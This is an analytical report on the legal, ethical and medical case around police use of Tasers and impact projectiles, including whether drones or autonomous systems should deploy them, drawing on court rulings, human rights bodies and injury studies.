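In Bryan v. MacPherson (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that firing Taser darts is an "intermediate, significant level of force" that needs a strong justification. Police in California had stopped Carl Bryan, 21, in 2005 for not wearing a seat belt. He got out of the car in boxer shorts and trainers, swearing at himself and hitting his own thighs. He was unarmed, stood some 20 feet from Officer Brian MacPherson and didn't try to run. MacPherson fired a Taser at him. Bryan's muscles locked and he fell face first onto the road, breaking four front teeth. The court found that a seat-belt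 offence and odd behaviour at a distance did not justify that force. It also counted it against MacPherson that he gave no warning and did not consider other tactics.

Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst (2016) concerned Ronald Armstrong, who had bipolar disorder and paranoid schizophrenia and had stopped taking his medication. His sister took him to a hospital in North Carolina, but he became frightened and left, and a doctor signed papers to have him brought back for his own safety. Police found him nearby, eating grass and putting out cigarettes on his tongue. When the papers were ready, he sat down and wrapped his arms and legs around a signpost. After trying for about 30 seconds to pull him off, an officer pressed a Taser against him and shocked him five times in roughly two minutes, but he held on harder. Officers eventually dragged him off and pinned him face down, and he stopped breathing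 and died.

The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, the Virginias and the Carolinas, held that the shocks were excessive. Police may use a Taser on a resisting person only when there is an immediate safety risk that the Taser is reasonably likely to cure. The three officers surrounding a man who was hugging a post faced no such risk. His refusal to let go counted as resistance, but it did not justify the shocks on its own. In both cases the officers escaped liability because the law had not been clear enough when they acted.

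Both rulings depend on someone being able to tell distress from aggression, which might be very hard for software. Bryan was shouting, making sudden movements and had left his car against orders, all of which a designer might list as signs of danger. But much simpler software could have avoided both injuries. A rule against firing at an unarmed person who is 20 feet from everybody else would have spared Bryan, and a rule against shocking a seated person who threatens nobody would have spared Armstrong. Neither rule requires any understanding of mental illness. Ruling out a shot generally takes less judgement than establishing that one is justified, so the case for letting software block a shot is much stronger than the case for letting it fire.

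### Britain's National Decision Model

Police in England and Wales learn to make such judgements using the National Decision Model, which the College of Policing maintains. It has five stages: gather information, assess the threat and form a working strategy, consider powers and policy, identify options, then act and review what happened. Officers are supposed to refer to the police code of ethics at every stage. After the review, they start again with what they have learned.

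This cycle looks possible to automate. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, describes robots in terms of a similar one, "sense-think-act", which a computer can run many times a second. That speed would help if a man dropped his knife just before the shot, but not with the slower parts of an encounter. A frightened man may need 20 seconds to take in an order, and a system that reassesses him hundreds of times in that period may record hundreds of refusals. The review stage also assumes that an officer can change strategy, by lowering the weapon, letting a colleague talk or asking what the man wants. A turret that can only warn and fire has nothing else to try, however well it runs the cycle. Armstrong's officers didn't change strategy either, and repeated the shock after it had made him hold on harder.

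British law also relies on belief. Under section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, a court judges a defendant's use of force in self-defence against the facts as the defendant genuinely believed them to be, so an honest mistake can be a defence. A machine has no beliefs, so the court would have to look for a human who held one. That might be the operator who switched the machine on at six o'clock, believing that only intruders would come that way. By midnight that belief may be out of date, and it was never about the particular person who came.

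### Self-defence when no officer is present

Danger to the officer is the justification for much police force. The Basic Principles allow firearms in "self-defence or defence of others", and Graham lists threats to officers alongside threats to other people. When police send a drone or a robot instead of an officer, only other people can be in danger.

Suppose the man in the bus shelter stands up and walks towards an officer with the knife in his hand. The officer may have only a second or two to decide, and may well be entitled to fire a Taser. If he walks towards a drone instead, with nobody else nearby, the worst he can do is break it. The drone can back away, hover out of reach, or be allowed to take the blow. Police could still cite the need to arrest him or to stop him damaging property, since the law usually allows some force for both, but these are much weaker justifications for an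 electric shock and a fall onto concrete. If a passenger is standing behind the drone, the defence of others applies as usual.

This is also true of remote control, because a pilot in another city is in no danger either. Allowing a machine to use force to protect itself therefore applies a human justification where the reason for it no longer exists. Taking the officer out of danger should lead to more waiting and less force, though EFF expects the opposite.

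As EFF warned, people confused by a machine may fail to obey it. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that they may also show fear or anxiety that the system wrongly classifies as a threat. A person might, for example, swat at a drone hovering near his face, a gesture an officer would probably understand.

Courts have ruled on unattended weapons before. In Katko v. Briney (1971), Iowa's Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun at leg height in the bedroom of an empty farmhouse, where it shot a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The court relied on the rule that owners may not do with a mechanical device what they could not lawfully do in person. Three years later, in People v. Ceballos, California's Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose pistol, rigged to his garage door, had shot a 16-year-old burglar in the face.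 It went further than the Iowa court, reasoning that even a person on the spot who might lawfully have fired could have realised there was no need to, whereas deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion".

Both cases were about deadly force, and the devices could not distinguish a burglar from a firefighter. The Iowa rule could allow a machine that fires only when a person standing there could lawfully have done so. The Californian reasoning is harder for a designer to satisfy, because the court objected that no one was present who might decide not to fire. Better sensors would only partly address that objection.

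### Does the law require a human to decide?

No major human rights treaty expressly requires a human to make each decision to use less-lethal force. The closest statements come from the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Human Rights Watch quotes two of them. The 2019 comment on the right to life states that countries should not develop or operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it is established that their use conforms with that right. The 2020 comment on peaceful assembly is firmer and states that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. Neither comment settles whether a human must decide each use of a less-lethal weapon such as a Taser. In 2016 Heyns and another special rapporteur,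 Maina Kiai, wrote that officials at an assembly must remain personally in control of the release of force, with no exception for less-lethal weapons. Their recommendation does not bind states.

Sinclair, writing about US law, is the most permissive of the main participants. He proposes an "inverse relationship between autonomy and lethality", meaning that the more a device decides for itself, the less dangerous its weapon should be. He would not give autonomous police robots weapons meant only to kill, but he thinks it would probably be reasonable for them to use less-lethal tools while working with a human. In his example, an officer at a domestic violence call launches a small drone from the boot of her car, and a colleague at the station controls any weapons it carries.

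Much depends on Sinclair's explicit assumption that robots will soon sense, think and act nearly as well as people. If they do, most objections about judgement no longer apply, whatever the weapon. If they don't, a weaker weapon makes each mistake less harmful but not less likely. Mistakes may even become more common, because police use less-lethal weapons in situations where they could never justify a gun. Armstrong's death also shows that an encounter involving a low-lethality weapon can be fatal. The human partner is not much of a safeguard when struggling with one person while the drone targets another.

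Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) holds that only a human being can make the decision to use force, "whether lethal or less lethal". Part of its argument is that the Basic Principles refer to police ethics, persuasion and negotiation, which imply a moral life that machines lack. This is true, but it is weak evidence that the drafters meant to rule machines out. In 1990 they assumed human officers because there was no alternative, just as older traffic laws assumed human drivers, and they probably never considered the question.

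Amnesty's argument about judgement is stronger, and Heyns had already emphasized it. In war, soldiers may attack people because of the group they belong to. Heyns wrote in the 2014 United Nations report that police have a much stronger duty to consider each case individually, including the intentions of the person facing them. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls this a duty to "individuate" the use of force. Heyns also pointed out that unmanned systems generally can't capture anyone, so they lack an alternative that officers have. According to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*, he told the General Assembly when presenting the report that even remote-controlled machines "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", which includes helping people in need.

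Human Rights Watch adds that software may misread tone of voice and facial expressions, and that it has little prospect of talking somebody down as a human could. It doubts that engineers could ever build a system that interprets people as well as people do. This is a prediction about technology, hedged in places with "at this point" and "at present". Software's limits in talking people down, in particular, seem a weak basis for a permanent objection. Software should also be compared with real officers, since MacPherson had all these human abilities and still shot a man in his underwear with a Taser for shouting.

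Amnesty argues that better machines would not solve the problem. If designers fix a machine's responses in advance, it can't keep reassessing the situation, but if they let it adapt to subtle cues, nobody can predict what it will do and people lose meaningful control over it. Designers could, however, let a wide range of cues cancel a shot and very few start one. The system would still be hard to predict, but most of its unexpected behaviour would be failures to fire. Such a failure could lead to a death if the weapon was replacing a gun. Still, the design suggests that Amnesty's dilemma applies much less to stopping force than to starting it.

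The argument from judgement supports a strong presumption against delegation, which evidence about a particular machine in a particular setting could in principle overcome. That is roughly the position in paragraph 4.2.4. In 2014 Heyns wrote only that "serious consideration" should go to whether autonomous systems could be lawful police weapons at all. He later went further than a presumption, concluding in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (2016) that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. He accepted machine autonomy where humans keep meaningful control, and thought it could then enhance human autonomy. On that view software may aim and track, but the people using it must meet a higher standard of responsibility because they have more control.

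### The dignity argument

Opponents have another argument, which would stand even if the machine never made an error. Human Rights Watch argues that respect for human dignity concerns how the decision to use force is made, as well as its result. On this view, someone who understands the value of a life must consider the person about to be harmed, whereas a machine processes that person as data points, under instructions that designers wrote before the encounter began. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, accepts that autonomous weapons might be able to obey the laws of war, but maintains on grounds of dignity that humans should still decide where complex values conflict.

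Most of this reasoning is about killing. Human Rights Watch writes of "life-and-death determinations" and of the natural human resistance to taking a life, and it isn't obvious how much of that applies to pepper spray. Heyns thought some of it did. He gave the example of unmanned systems used against striking mineworkers, which people could easily see as treating the miners as less than human even if nobody died. That seems right, because pain and humiliation are also matters of dignity, and human rights law prohibits degrading treatment whether or not it kills.

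But the example involves remote-controlled machines as well as autonomous ones, so software making the decision can't be the only thing that degrades the miners. Conversely, an electric fence hurts people without any human decision, yet few would call a clearly marked one an affront to dignity. A defender of the argument could reply that the fence doesn't select anyone, and that people can see it and stay away. If so, the objection is to machines that select people, and a gas system at a marked boundary would be less offensive than a drone that follows someone down the street.

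Courts have sometimes treated dignity as an absolute limit. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, because the law treated the innocent passengers as mere objects for saving others. The number of lives the shot might save on the ground did not matter. The ruling shows that dignity can override a favourable casualty count, but it is weaker support for the claim that dignity depends on who or what decides, because under that law a human minister would have given the order.

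Human approval doesn't automatically meet the dignity objection. An operator who approves force against 40 flagged people an hour is barely considering any of them as an individual. If dignity requires real attention to the person about to be hurt, that requirement rules out some human-approved systems as well as the autonomous ones.

Suppose careful trials showed that an autonomous system injured half as many people as officers did in the same situations, and wrongly targeted fewer people. Sinclair would presumably let it work beside a human. UN Human Rights might allow it if the state could ensure lawful use. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch would still want it prohibited, however few people it injured.

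## Injuries and deaths from electroshock weapons

To show that a machine injures fewer people than officers do, we first need to know how many people officers injure. Nielsen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of real police encounters and found that the reported share of people injured by electroshock weapons ranged from 0 to 75.6 percent of those shocked. Much of that range probably comes from differences in how police forces and researchers count injuries. The disagreement about deaths is harder to resolve, because an autopsy often can't show whether the shock killed the person.

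### Routes to harm

Most injuries are dart wounds. A dart usually leaves a hole about a millimetre across, and an officer pulls it out on the spot. A few darts hit more dangerous places. Riba, Samones and Dukes (2025), in *Intracranial Penetrating Taser Dart Injury*, describe a previously healthy 52-year-old man who arrived at hospital drowsy and disoriented with a dart through the front of his skull. He left before surgeons could operate and later said the barb had come out in a nonmedical setting. Bleetman and colleagues list the eyes, mouth, neck and genitals as other injury sites. They also warn that darts from the TASER 7, launched in 2018, are heavier and faster than earlier ones and may go in deeper, so older studies may understate the wounds it causes.

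Falls cause some of the worst injuries, because a person whose muscles have locked can't put out a hand. Carl Bryan broke his teeth on the road this way. How high a person is standing and how hard the surface below is can therefore matter more than any property of the current.

The contraction can also injure someone who doesn't fall. *Thoracic Compression Fracture as a Result of Taser Discharge* (Tyagi, Gill and Felton, 2017) describes a 23-year-old prison employee who volunteered for a demonstration. Colleagues attached the leads to his shoulder and ankle and shocked him for five seconds, and his back muscles contracted hard enough to fracture three vertebrae. The other two cases in the literature also involved law enforcement officers at demonstrations. People under arrest probably suffer these fractures too, but doctors are likely slower to scan their backs than an officer's.

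The effect on the heart is the most disputed. If current reaches the heart muscle, the pulses can trigger heartbeats, which cardiologists call capture. A captured heart may beat too fast to pump properly, and the rhythm can break down into ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes without treatment. In one laboratory trial of 45 people, an experimental Taser captured one participant's heart, and the weapon never went on sale in that form. This danger is one reason for rules that keep darts away from the chest.

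Long or repeated shocks may add to these dangers by interfering with breathing and exhausting the muscles. In a study of 23 law enforcement trainees, participants breathed in less air while the current was on and breathed normally once it stopped. A fit trainee can tolerate this for five seconds, but it may be harder to tolerate for someone already out of breath after a fight.

Electroshock weapons rarely start fires, but these fires can be fatal. Bleetman and colleagues attribute one British death to a Taser alone. The man had poured fuel over himself, and the discharge ignited it.

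Finally, what officers do after the shock sometimes injures or kills people. Ronald Armstrong stopped breathing after officers had shocked him five times and pinned him face down. Restraint can impair breathing even without a Taser, so a death like his has at least two possible causes within minutes of each other.

### How often people are hurt

The best-known field study is *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons* (2009), led by William Bozeman. It tracked every use of an electroshock weapon on a suspect at six US agencies over three years, covering 1,201 people. Physicians reviewed the police and medical records and graded each injury by criteria they had set in advance. Three people, or 0.25 percent, had a moderate or severe injury. Two had bleeding or bruising inside the skull from falls, and the third had rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can damage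 the kidneys. Dart punctures made up 83 percent of the mild injuries.

A second study led by Bozeman had a similar result. In *Injuries Associated with Police Use of Force* (2018), Bozeman, Stopyra and colleagues tracked every use of force at three mid-sized police agencies for two years. They found no significant injuries in 504 uses of electroshock weapons, a result statistically compatible with a true rate of significant injury of up to 0.9 percent.

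*Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) reports much less reassuring results from 2,348 encounters involving less-lethal weapons at 17 large US agencies between 2015 and 2019. The first three columns of figures below show what police recorded. The last column shows the estimated share of people who would have gone to hospital or died if officers had used that weapon in every encounter, after adjusting for differences such as the person's age, resistance and possession of a weapon.

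| Weapon | No injury | Injury, no hospital | Hospital or death | Hospital or death, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical irritant, mostly hand-held spray | 73% | 25% | 2% | 4% |
| Electroshock weapon | 56% | 33% | 11% | 13% |
| Baton, projectile or other impact weapon | 27% | 50% | 24% | 16% |
| Police dog | 18% | 32% | 50% | 37% |

Among people shocked by police, Bozeman's physicians judged 0.25 percent to have serious injuries, while Petersen and colleagues found police records of hospitalisation for 11 percent. Both studies are respectable, so a seller and an opponent of the weapons could each quote a figure that suits them, but the 44-fold difference seems to come mainly from measuring different things. The hospitalised group may include people who needed a dart removed, had taken drugs or had been hurt in the struggle before the shock. Petersen and colleagues also could not tell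 which weapon had caused an injury when officers used several, though this happened in only about 3.5 percent of encounters. They chose agencies with unusually many police shootings, whose encounters may be more violent than average.

Both numbers can be right, because 0.25 percent is closer to the risk of serious injury from the weapon, while 11 percent is closer to the share of encounters that involve a hospital. Anyone planning medical cover for a drone programme needs the 11 percent figure, but it is uncertain. *Removal of an Embedded Taser Probe in the Glans Penis*, a case report, cites estimates that only 0.25 to 1 percent of people shocked need an emergency department or a hospital bed.

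The weapons' ranking by injury rate is more consistent across studies than the rates themselves. In the better studies that Nielsen and colleagues reviewed, the average injury rate was 6 percent for pepper spray, 26.8 percent for electroshock weapons, 31.4 percent for physical force and 40.7 percent for batons. Petersen and colleagues also ranked pepper spray below electroshock weapons, and found no significant difference between the two in how often officers were hurt. But the encounters they studied mostly involved one person, and they did not measure how often each weapon failed to stop somebody.

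### Why the comparisons disagree

Nielsen and colleagues found four studies that compared electroshock weapons with all other types of force combined. The risk ratios for injury were 0.13, 0.17, 0.35 and 13.75. These estimates range from an 87 percent lower risk with the weapon to a risk nearly 14 times as high.

Reported injury rates may differ partly because some police forces record dart punctures as injuries and others don't. A police force that does will record an injury almost every time a dart reaches the skin. *Quantum of Force* (2015) analysed injuries with and without punctures, and found that including them significantly raised the number. It argues for leaving them out because researchers don't count equally trivial marks from other kinds of force. That is sensible for comparing weapons, provided that a dart in the eye still counts as an injury.

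Punctures can't be the whole explanation, though. Only two of the 19 studies clearly excluded them, and their ratios of 0.17 and 0.35 fit the theory. But the lowest ratio, 0.13, comes from *The impact of conducted energy devices and other types of force*, which did not clearly exclude them. That study covered two agencies and found much lower odds of injury with electroshock weapons in one and no relationship in the other, although the same researchers analysed both.

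The two agencies gave their officers different alternatives to the weapon. The low figure is from Miami-Dade in Florida, whose patrol officers did not carry pepper spray, so "all other force" there meant mostly hands, fists and dogs. In Richland County, South Carolina, where the weapon made no difference, deputies also had pepper spray, which rarely injures anyone. Terrill and Paoline (2011), in *Conducted Energy Devices (CEDs) and Citizen Injuries*, also found that the result depended on the type of force used for comparison, within a single study of nearly 14,000 incidents at seven agencies. Nielsen and colleagues report the study's ratios as 3.04 against pepper spray, 1.65 against physical force and 0.4 against a group that included batons, bean bags, dogs and firearms.

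The extreme ratios, 0.13 and 13.75, are also less extreme than they look because both are odds ratios from logistic regression. Odds are the number of people injured divided by the number not injured, and when injuries are common, an odds ratio is much further from 1 than the risk ratio.

If other kinds of force injure 70 people in 100, the odds of injury are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.13 gives odds of 0.30, which means 23 injured in 100 and a risk ratio of 0.33. If other force in another city injures only 20 in 100, multiplying those odds by 13.75 gives 77 injured in 100 and a risk ratio of about 3.9. In this example, converting to risk ratios shrinks the hundredfold gap between the published odds ratios to about twelvefold. The injury rates used here are hypothetical, but actual rates also differed between the cities. Police recorded injuries to 56 percent of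 suspects in Miami-Dade and 28.5 percent in Tucson, Arizona, where the 13.75 comes from.

Officers' choices explain some of the remaining differences in injury rates. Nielsen and colleagues point out that a force that readily uses Tasers instead of grabbing or shoving people will record few injuries per use, because many of those people would not have fought. A buyer who demands only a low injury rate could therefore reward whoever shocks the most people.

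### Counting deaths

Published death counts are even harder to compare than injury rates. The ACLU of Arizona cites an Amnesty International count of at least 330 people who died after police shocked them with Tasers between 2001 and 2008. Reuters later built a larger database, mostly from US cases. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* (Baliatsas, Gerbecks and colleagues, 2021) reports that autopsy reports in 163 of the Reuters cases named the weapon as the cause of death or a contributing factor. The Associated Press counted more than 1,000 people who died between 2012 and 2021 after police used force other than gunfire, including people whom officers held down or struck without using a Taser.

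The Amnesty figure counts deaths that followed a shock, whatever their cause. The Reuters figure of 163 counts deaths that a medical examiner linked to the weapon, so it leaves out cases where the examiner missed the link or reporters couldn't obtain an autopsy. The Associated Press figure is not specific to electroshock weapons. None of the three can be used to calculate the risk of death, because nobody has a reliable count of how many people US police shocked over those years.

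Britain comes closer to having a count of firings to compare with deaths. Bleetman and colleagues report that police fired darts on more than 26,000 occasions in the four years to March 2021. Since the weapon was introduced in 2003, there has been one death by fire and a small number of deaths to which the shock contributed. They call the weapons "relatively safe" if police use them lawfully and only when milder options won't do. The 26,000 figure looks too high, because police fired nearly 3,250 times in the last of those four years, so the other three would have had to average about 7,600. It may include occasions when officers drew the weapon without firing it.

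Field studies are too small to establish how often electroshock weapons kill. If the weapons killed one person in every 1,000, a study of 1,201 people would have about a 30 percent chance of recording no deaths from them. Petersen and colleagues recorded two deaths from electroshock weapons, too few to give a reliable rate.

Other studies compare a whole police force before and after it adopts the weapon. Three of the four such studies in Nielsen and colleagues' review found that injuries to suspects fell by between 30 and 78 percent. The fourth looked at sudden deaths in custody where police had not used lethal force, and found 6.4 times as many in the year after adoption. Both findings could be true, because Tasers could prevent many bruises from punches while occasionally killing someone who would have survived being punched. But sudden deaths in custody are so rare that a few extra cases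 can produce a large ratio.

### Why doctors disagree about the cause

When a man who has taken cocaine dies after a struggle with officers, repeated shocks and face-down restraint in handcuffs, any of these might have killed him, as might an undiagnosed heart condition. British inquests have tended to name several causes. The inquest into Jordon Begley's death found that both the Taser and the restraint had contributed. The inquest into Adrian McDonald's death attributed it to cocaine and the stress of an incident involving dog bites and a Taser.

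Defenders of electroshock weapons argue that police often use them on people already close to collapse. Two of the 1,201 people in the 2009 study died, and the medical examiners did not find that the weapon had contributed to either death. Both people had struggled hard with police. One had an enlarged, weakened heart and cocaine in the blood, and the other had taken antipsychotic drugs. They collapsed five and 20 minutes after the shock, whereas someone whose heart goes into fibrillation normally loses consciousness within seconds. The delay is evidence against a direct electrical effect on the heart, but it doesn't rule out that the shock made an exhausted person's condition worse.

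Critics reply that an abnormal heart rhythm leaves no trace for a pathologist to find. Cocaine shows up in the blood and an enlarged heart is visible at autopsy, so an examiner who relies on physical evidence tends to blame those. The cardiologist Douglas Zipes published a paper in 2012 on cardiac arrests that followed Taser shocks. Mark Kroll and colleagues responded in the same journal in 2014, asking whether such cases were "coincidental or causal".

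The wording of death certificates also affects which deaths are attributed to electroshock weapons. *Mortality Classification for Deaths With Nonfirearm Force by Police, 2012-2021* treats a heart condition as related to force only if the certificate also mentions the electroshock weapon, since the same condition can follow a drug overdose. The rule is reasonable, but if an examiner writes "cardiac arrhythmia" and leaves out the Taser, the statistics will not link the death to the weapon.

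For years, many medical examiners could also attribute deaths to "excited delirium", a supposed state of extreme agitation, strength and overheating that could kill by itself. It never became a formal diagnosis, and in 2023 the main US associations of medical examiners and emergency physicians both withdrew their support for it. Its supposed symptoms are close to what one would expect from a terrified person whom police are shocking and holding down. An unknown number of older death certificates therefore cite a condition that drew attention away from the role of police force, and statistics based on them will understate that role. The Taser didn't necessarily cause each of those deaths, since restraint or drugs may have done so.

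### What the volunteer trials can settle

The best evidence for defenders of electroshock weapons comes from controlled trials. Baliatsas and colleagues reviewed 33 of them and found no consistent link between shocks and serious health problems. A few trials found that memory and learning were worse for up to an hour, and one trial with 24 US Air Force personnel found changes in heart tracings that suggested a risk of dangerous rhythms. The other effects were mostly small rises in heart rate, blood pressure or markers of muscle exertion. The reviewers rate the risk as low when police use the weapon as the researchers did.

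Police can rarely reproduce the conditions of the trials. In 27 of the trials the participants included law enforcement officers, who are generally fit, and in 30 the longest shock was 15 seconds or less. Researchers often attached the wires with clips instead of firing darts. Axon's guidance, as Baliatsas and colleagues summarise it, suggests that the weapon is safe for healthy, sober people who are neither young nor old, are not pregnant and have no psychiatric disorders, if the shock lasts a few seconds and hits certain parts of the body. That leaves out a large share of the people police are likely to shock. Ethics rules prevent researchers from testing the weapon on most of the excluded groups, so no trial has shown whether it is safe for them.

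Axon at least partly funded 17 of the 33 trials. Baliatsas and colleagues found no clear sign that these trials were more favourable, though critics suspect that the funding biased the results. Six of the 17 reported some bodily change, compared with nine of the 12 that named another funder, although three of those nine found only changes considered clinically unimportant. This difference gives the critics some support, but the numbers are small enough that it could be chance. Axon's trials also tended to be smaller, which made them less likely to detect a rare harm. The choice of what to study may matter more than any bias in the results. Many trials measured acid levels in the blood of healthy officers, which is weak evidence of the risk to a man with heart disease and cocaine in his system.

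In their 2024 review *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)*, the Cologne cardiologists Ackmann and Steven conclude that the weapons have a good overall safety profile but can in rare cases have severe or life-threatening effects. This is probably the fairest summary of the medical evidence. The deaths in which doctors suspect a contribution tend to involve long or repeated shocks combined with drugs or heart disease. For someone deciding whether to allow the weapon, whether the person would have lived without the shock matters more than whether the shock was the only cause of death. If a man with a weak heart dies after a shock but would have survived 20 minutes of conversation, his death is a result of the decision to shock him, even if a healthy man would have recovered.

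### Thirty-second shocks for drones

When an officer fires a Taser, colleagues can use the five seconds of current to reach the person and put on handcuffs. A drone may arrive long before any officer does. Once the current stops, the person can stand up, so whoever controls the drone has to keep the current on or accept that the person may get away.

*Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* (2025) gives this as a reason for testing longer shocks. It reports a trial of the TASER 10, the model that fires one dart at a time, on 14 volunteers with an average age of 34. The researchers placed two darts by hand in each volunteer's bare skin, on the lower front of the body in seven people and the lower back in the other seven. The current ran for up to 30 seconds, and volunteers could press a button to stop it after 20 seconds.

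Half of the participants chose to stop the shock. Six did so within about two seconds of the earliest moment allowed, and a seventh lasted 28.8 seconds. The article describes the initial sensation as a brief, pressure-like pain and the discomfort afterwards as similar to a large mosquito bite. The stopping times suggest that the pain between the initial sensation and the end of the shock was much worse.

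The researchers examined the skin before the shock, immediately after it and a day later. They found small punctures, a little bleeding and some pale skin around the darts, but no burns. They asked the volunteers to report any worsening within 48 hours, and nobody did. The researchers conclude that shocks of 20 to 30 seconds carry no higher risk to "the skin and underlying tissue" than the usual five-second shock. The finding about skin is plausible, but the trial had no five-second comparison group and the researchers only looked at the wounds from outside, so the trial is weak evidence about the tissue underneath.

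The trial provides no evidence about the injuries that matter most. The article reports no measurements of heart rhythm, breathing or blood. The darts were placed by hand, so the trial could not show what happens when they hit at more than 50 metres a second, and they were placed on the lower body, which is safer than the chest. The trial also did not test falls. Even a complication that affected one person in ten would have had nearly a one in four chance of not appearing among the 14 volunteers, none of whom had just been in a fight with police.

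Earlier research does little to fill this gap, since only one of the 33 trials in Baliatsas and colleagues' review used a 30-second shock. That trial involved 11 officers and found a mild build-up of lactic acid, as happens in hard exercise. Another trial, with four patients who had implanted heart devices, shows why duration could matter. The implanted defibrillators misclassified the Taser's pulses as a dangerous heart rhythm. They did not deliver a shock of their own because the Taser stopped after five seconds, and nobody has tested how they would respond to a 30-second shock.

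The independence of the TASER 10 trial is also open to question. Its volunteers were attending an Axon training course, and each received $500 and an Axon electroshock weapon. Two of its four authors, J. D. Ho and D. M. Dawes, also worked on much of the earlier company-funded research, and one or the other was lead author on 16 of the 17 manufacturer-funded trials that Baliatsas and colleagues reviewed. This doesn't make the observations false, and other researchers could repeat them cheaply. But the observations cover only healthy skin in 14 volunteers, and a company that wants a drone to deliver 30-second shocks would need evidence about hearts and breathing, preferably from people it hasn't paid.

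## Injuries and deaths from impact projectiles, tear gas and pepper spray

Police use impact projectiles and tear gas largely on crowds, where often nobody counts the shots or the people hit, so most of the evidence about these weapons comes from doctors' reports on patients they treated. These reports are good evidence of how a rubber bullet can injure an eye, but they don't reliably show how often that happens.

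### What "3 percent died" means

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar et al., 2017) is the main count of deaths and injuries from impact projectiles. It covers 1,984 people from 26 articles published between 1990 and mid-2017. Of these people, 53 died (3 percent) and 300 survived with a permanent disability, usually loss of sight. Strikes to the head and neck caused 49.1 percent of the deaths and 82.6 percent of the disabilities.

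The 3 percent is the death rate among people whose injuries appeared in published studies, not the chance that a shot will kill. One of the 26 studies is about lethal injuries in Israel, so all 17 people in it died. Another describes 29 children with head wounds from plastic bullets, ten of whom died, and a third reports nine deaths among 61 people hit by rubber-coated metal bullets. These three studies supply 36 of the 53 deaths. Without them, 17 of the remaining 1,877 people died, or 0.9 percent, which is also not a death rate per shot. Since dropping three studies cuts the figure by two thirds, the 3 percent mostly reflects which cases surgeons and pathologists chose to write up.

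The disability figures have the same weakness. Seven of the studies covered only eye injuries, and they account for 249 of the 300 disabilities. If orthopaedic surgeons had published as much as eye surgeons, the share of disabilities from head and neck strikes would probably be much lower.

Lethal in Disguise 2's *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* adds 19 studies from 2016 to 2021. Of the 2,190 people in them, 12 died and at least 945 had permanent injuries. The combined total is now 4,174 people and 65 deaths, though a few people may be counted twice because the two search periods overlap. Between the two reviews, the share who died fell from 3 percent to about 0.5 percent, while the share with permanent injuries rose from 15 to 43 percent. We can't infer much about the weapons in general from either change, because 76 percent of the newer cases come from Kashmir, where Indian police fire metal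 birdshot at crowds and doctors wrote mainly about eye injuries.

Petersen and colleagues used police records, which should provide a better denominator, but they grouped projectiles with batons, so their figures can't isolate the risk from projectiles. None of the three deaths in the study followed the use of an impact weapon or an irritant. Each of those groups made up only about a tenth of the encounters, so the lack of deaths is weak evidence of safety.

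### Aim point

Data on where rounds land are much more useful to a designer than the totals. In Haar's projectile review, 261 of 310 eye injuries (84 percent) ended in permanent blindness. Only seven of 738 injuries to arms and legs, or about 1 percent, left a permanent disability. (The paper prints this as 0.009 percent, apparently a slip.) People with mild eye injuries are less likely to appear in a surgeon's case series, so the true gap between eye and limb injuries is probably smaller, but selection is unlikely to explain most of it.

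Head and neck injuries caused 26 of the 53 deaths, and chest and abdominal injuries caused another 15. Shots to the limbs are safer, but most of the recorded bone, joint and muscle injuries to limbs needed professional care, and one person died after a severe knee injury let an air bubble travel to the lungs.

The best argument in the injury record for letting software aim is probably that stress would not affect its accuracy. Lethal in Disguise 2 cites evidence that stress makes human shooters considerably less accurate. It also reports that newer rounds are precise enough, at their intended range, to stay within the lower third of a person's body. A turret that holds its aim on a thigh could therefore plausibly avoid many of the worst injuries.

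Aiming software can't do much about what happens after the shot. One maker of pepper balls (plastic capsules filled with irritant) lists a speed of 320 feet per second and a range of more than 150 feet. At 150 feet, a capsule takes nearly half a second to arrive. If a person crouches in that time, perhaps because they have seen the gun, a round that the software correctly aimed at the leg can hit them in the face.

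### Distance and type of round

An impact projectile is fastest near the muzzle, where it is more likely to break the skin or rupture an organ. At long range it has slowed down but may drift off course and hit a face or a bystander. For sponge rounds, Lethal in Disguise 2 gives a minimum range of 10 to 15 metres and a maximum of 50.

The reviews can't give an engineer a curve of injury against distance, because in most cases nobody could establish the exact distance afterwards. Eight of the 26 articles in the 2017 review either linked severe injuries to short range or found that police had fired from closer than they should have. The remaining evidence comes from individual deaths. In Johannesburg in 2021, police shot Mthokozisi Ntumba, a 35-year-old civil servant, as he left a medical clinic during a student protest. They were using shotgun cartridges that each hold two rubber balls, and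 a ballistics expert concluded that the fatal shot came from close range.

Metal makes a round more dangerous. Rounds containing it account for 237 of the 300 disabilities in the 2017 review and all 12 deaths in the later one. They include bean-bag rounds, which are cloth bags of small metal pellets. In Bogotá in 2019, a police captain fired one at Dilan Cruz, an 18-year-old who had just thrown a grenade back at officers. It hit him in the back of the head and killed him. The round was unmodified and matched the manufacturer's data sheet.

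Cartridges that release several projectiles at once account for 82 percent of the injuries and deaths in the later review and 96 percent of the eye injuries. The projectiles spread into a cone, so nobody can aim them at one leg or reliably at one person. In Chile in 2019, police used cartridges that each released 12 dense rubber-composite balls, and more than 400 people suffered eye injuries. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a newer review, describes a long and continuing series of eye injuries there from similar ammunition and warns that under-reporting may keep such weapons in use.

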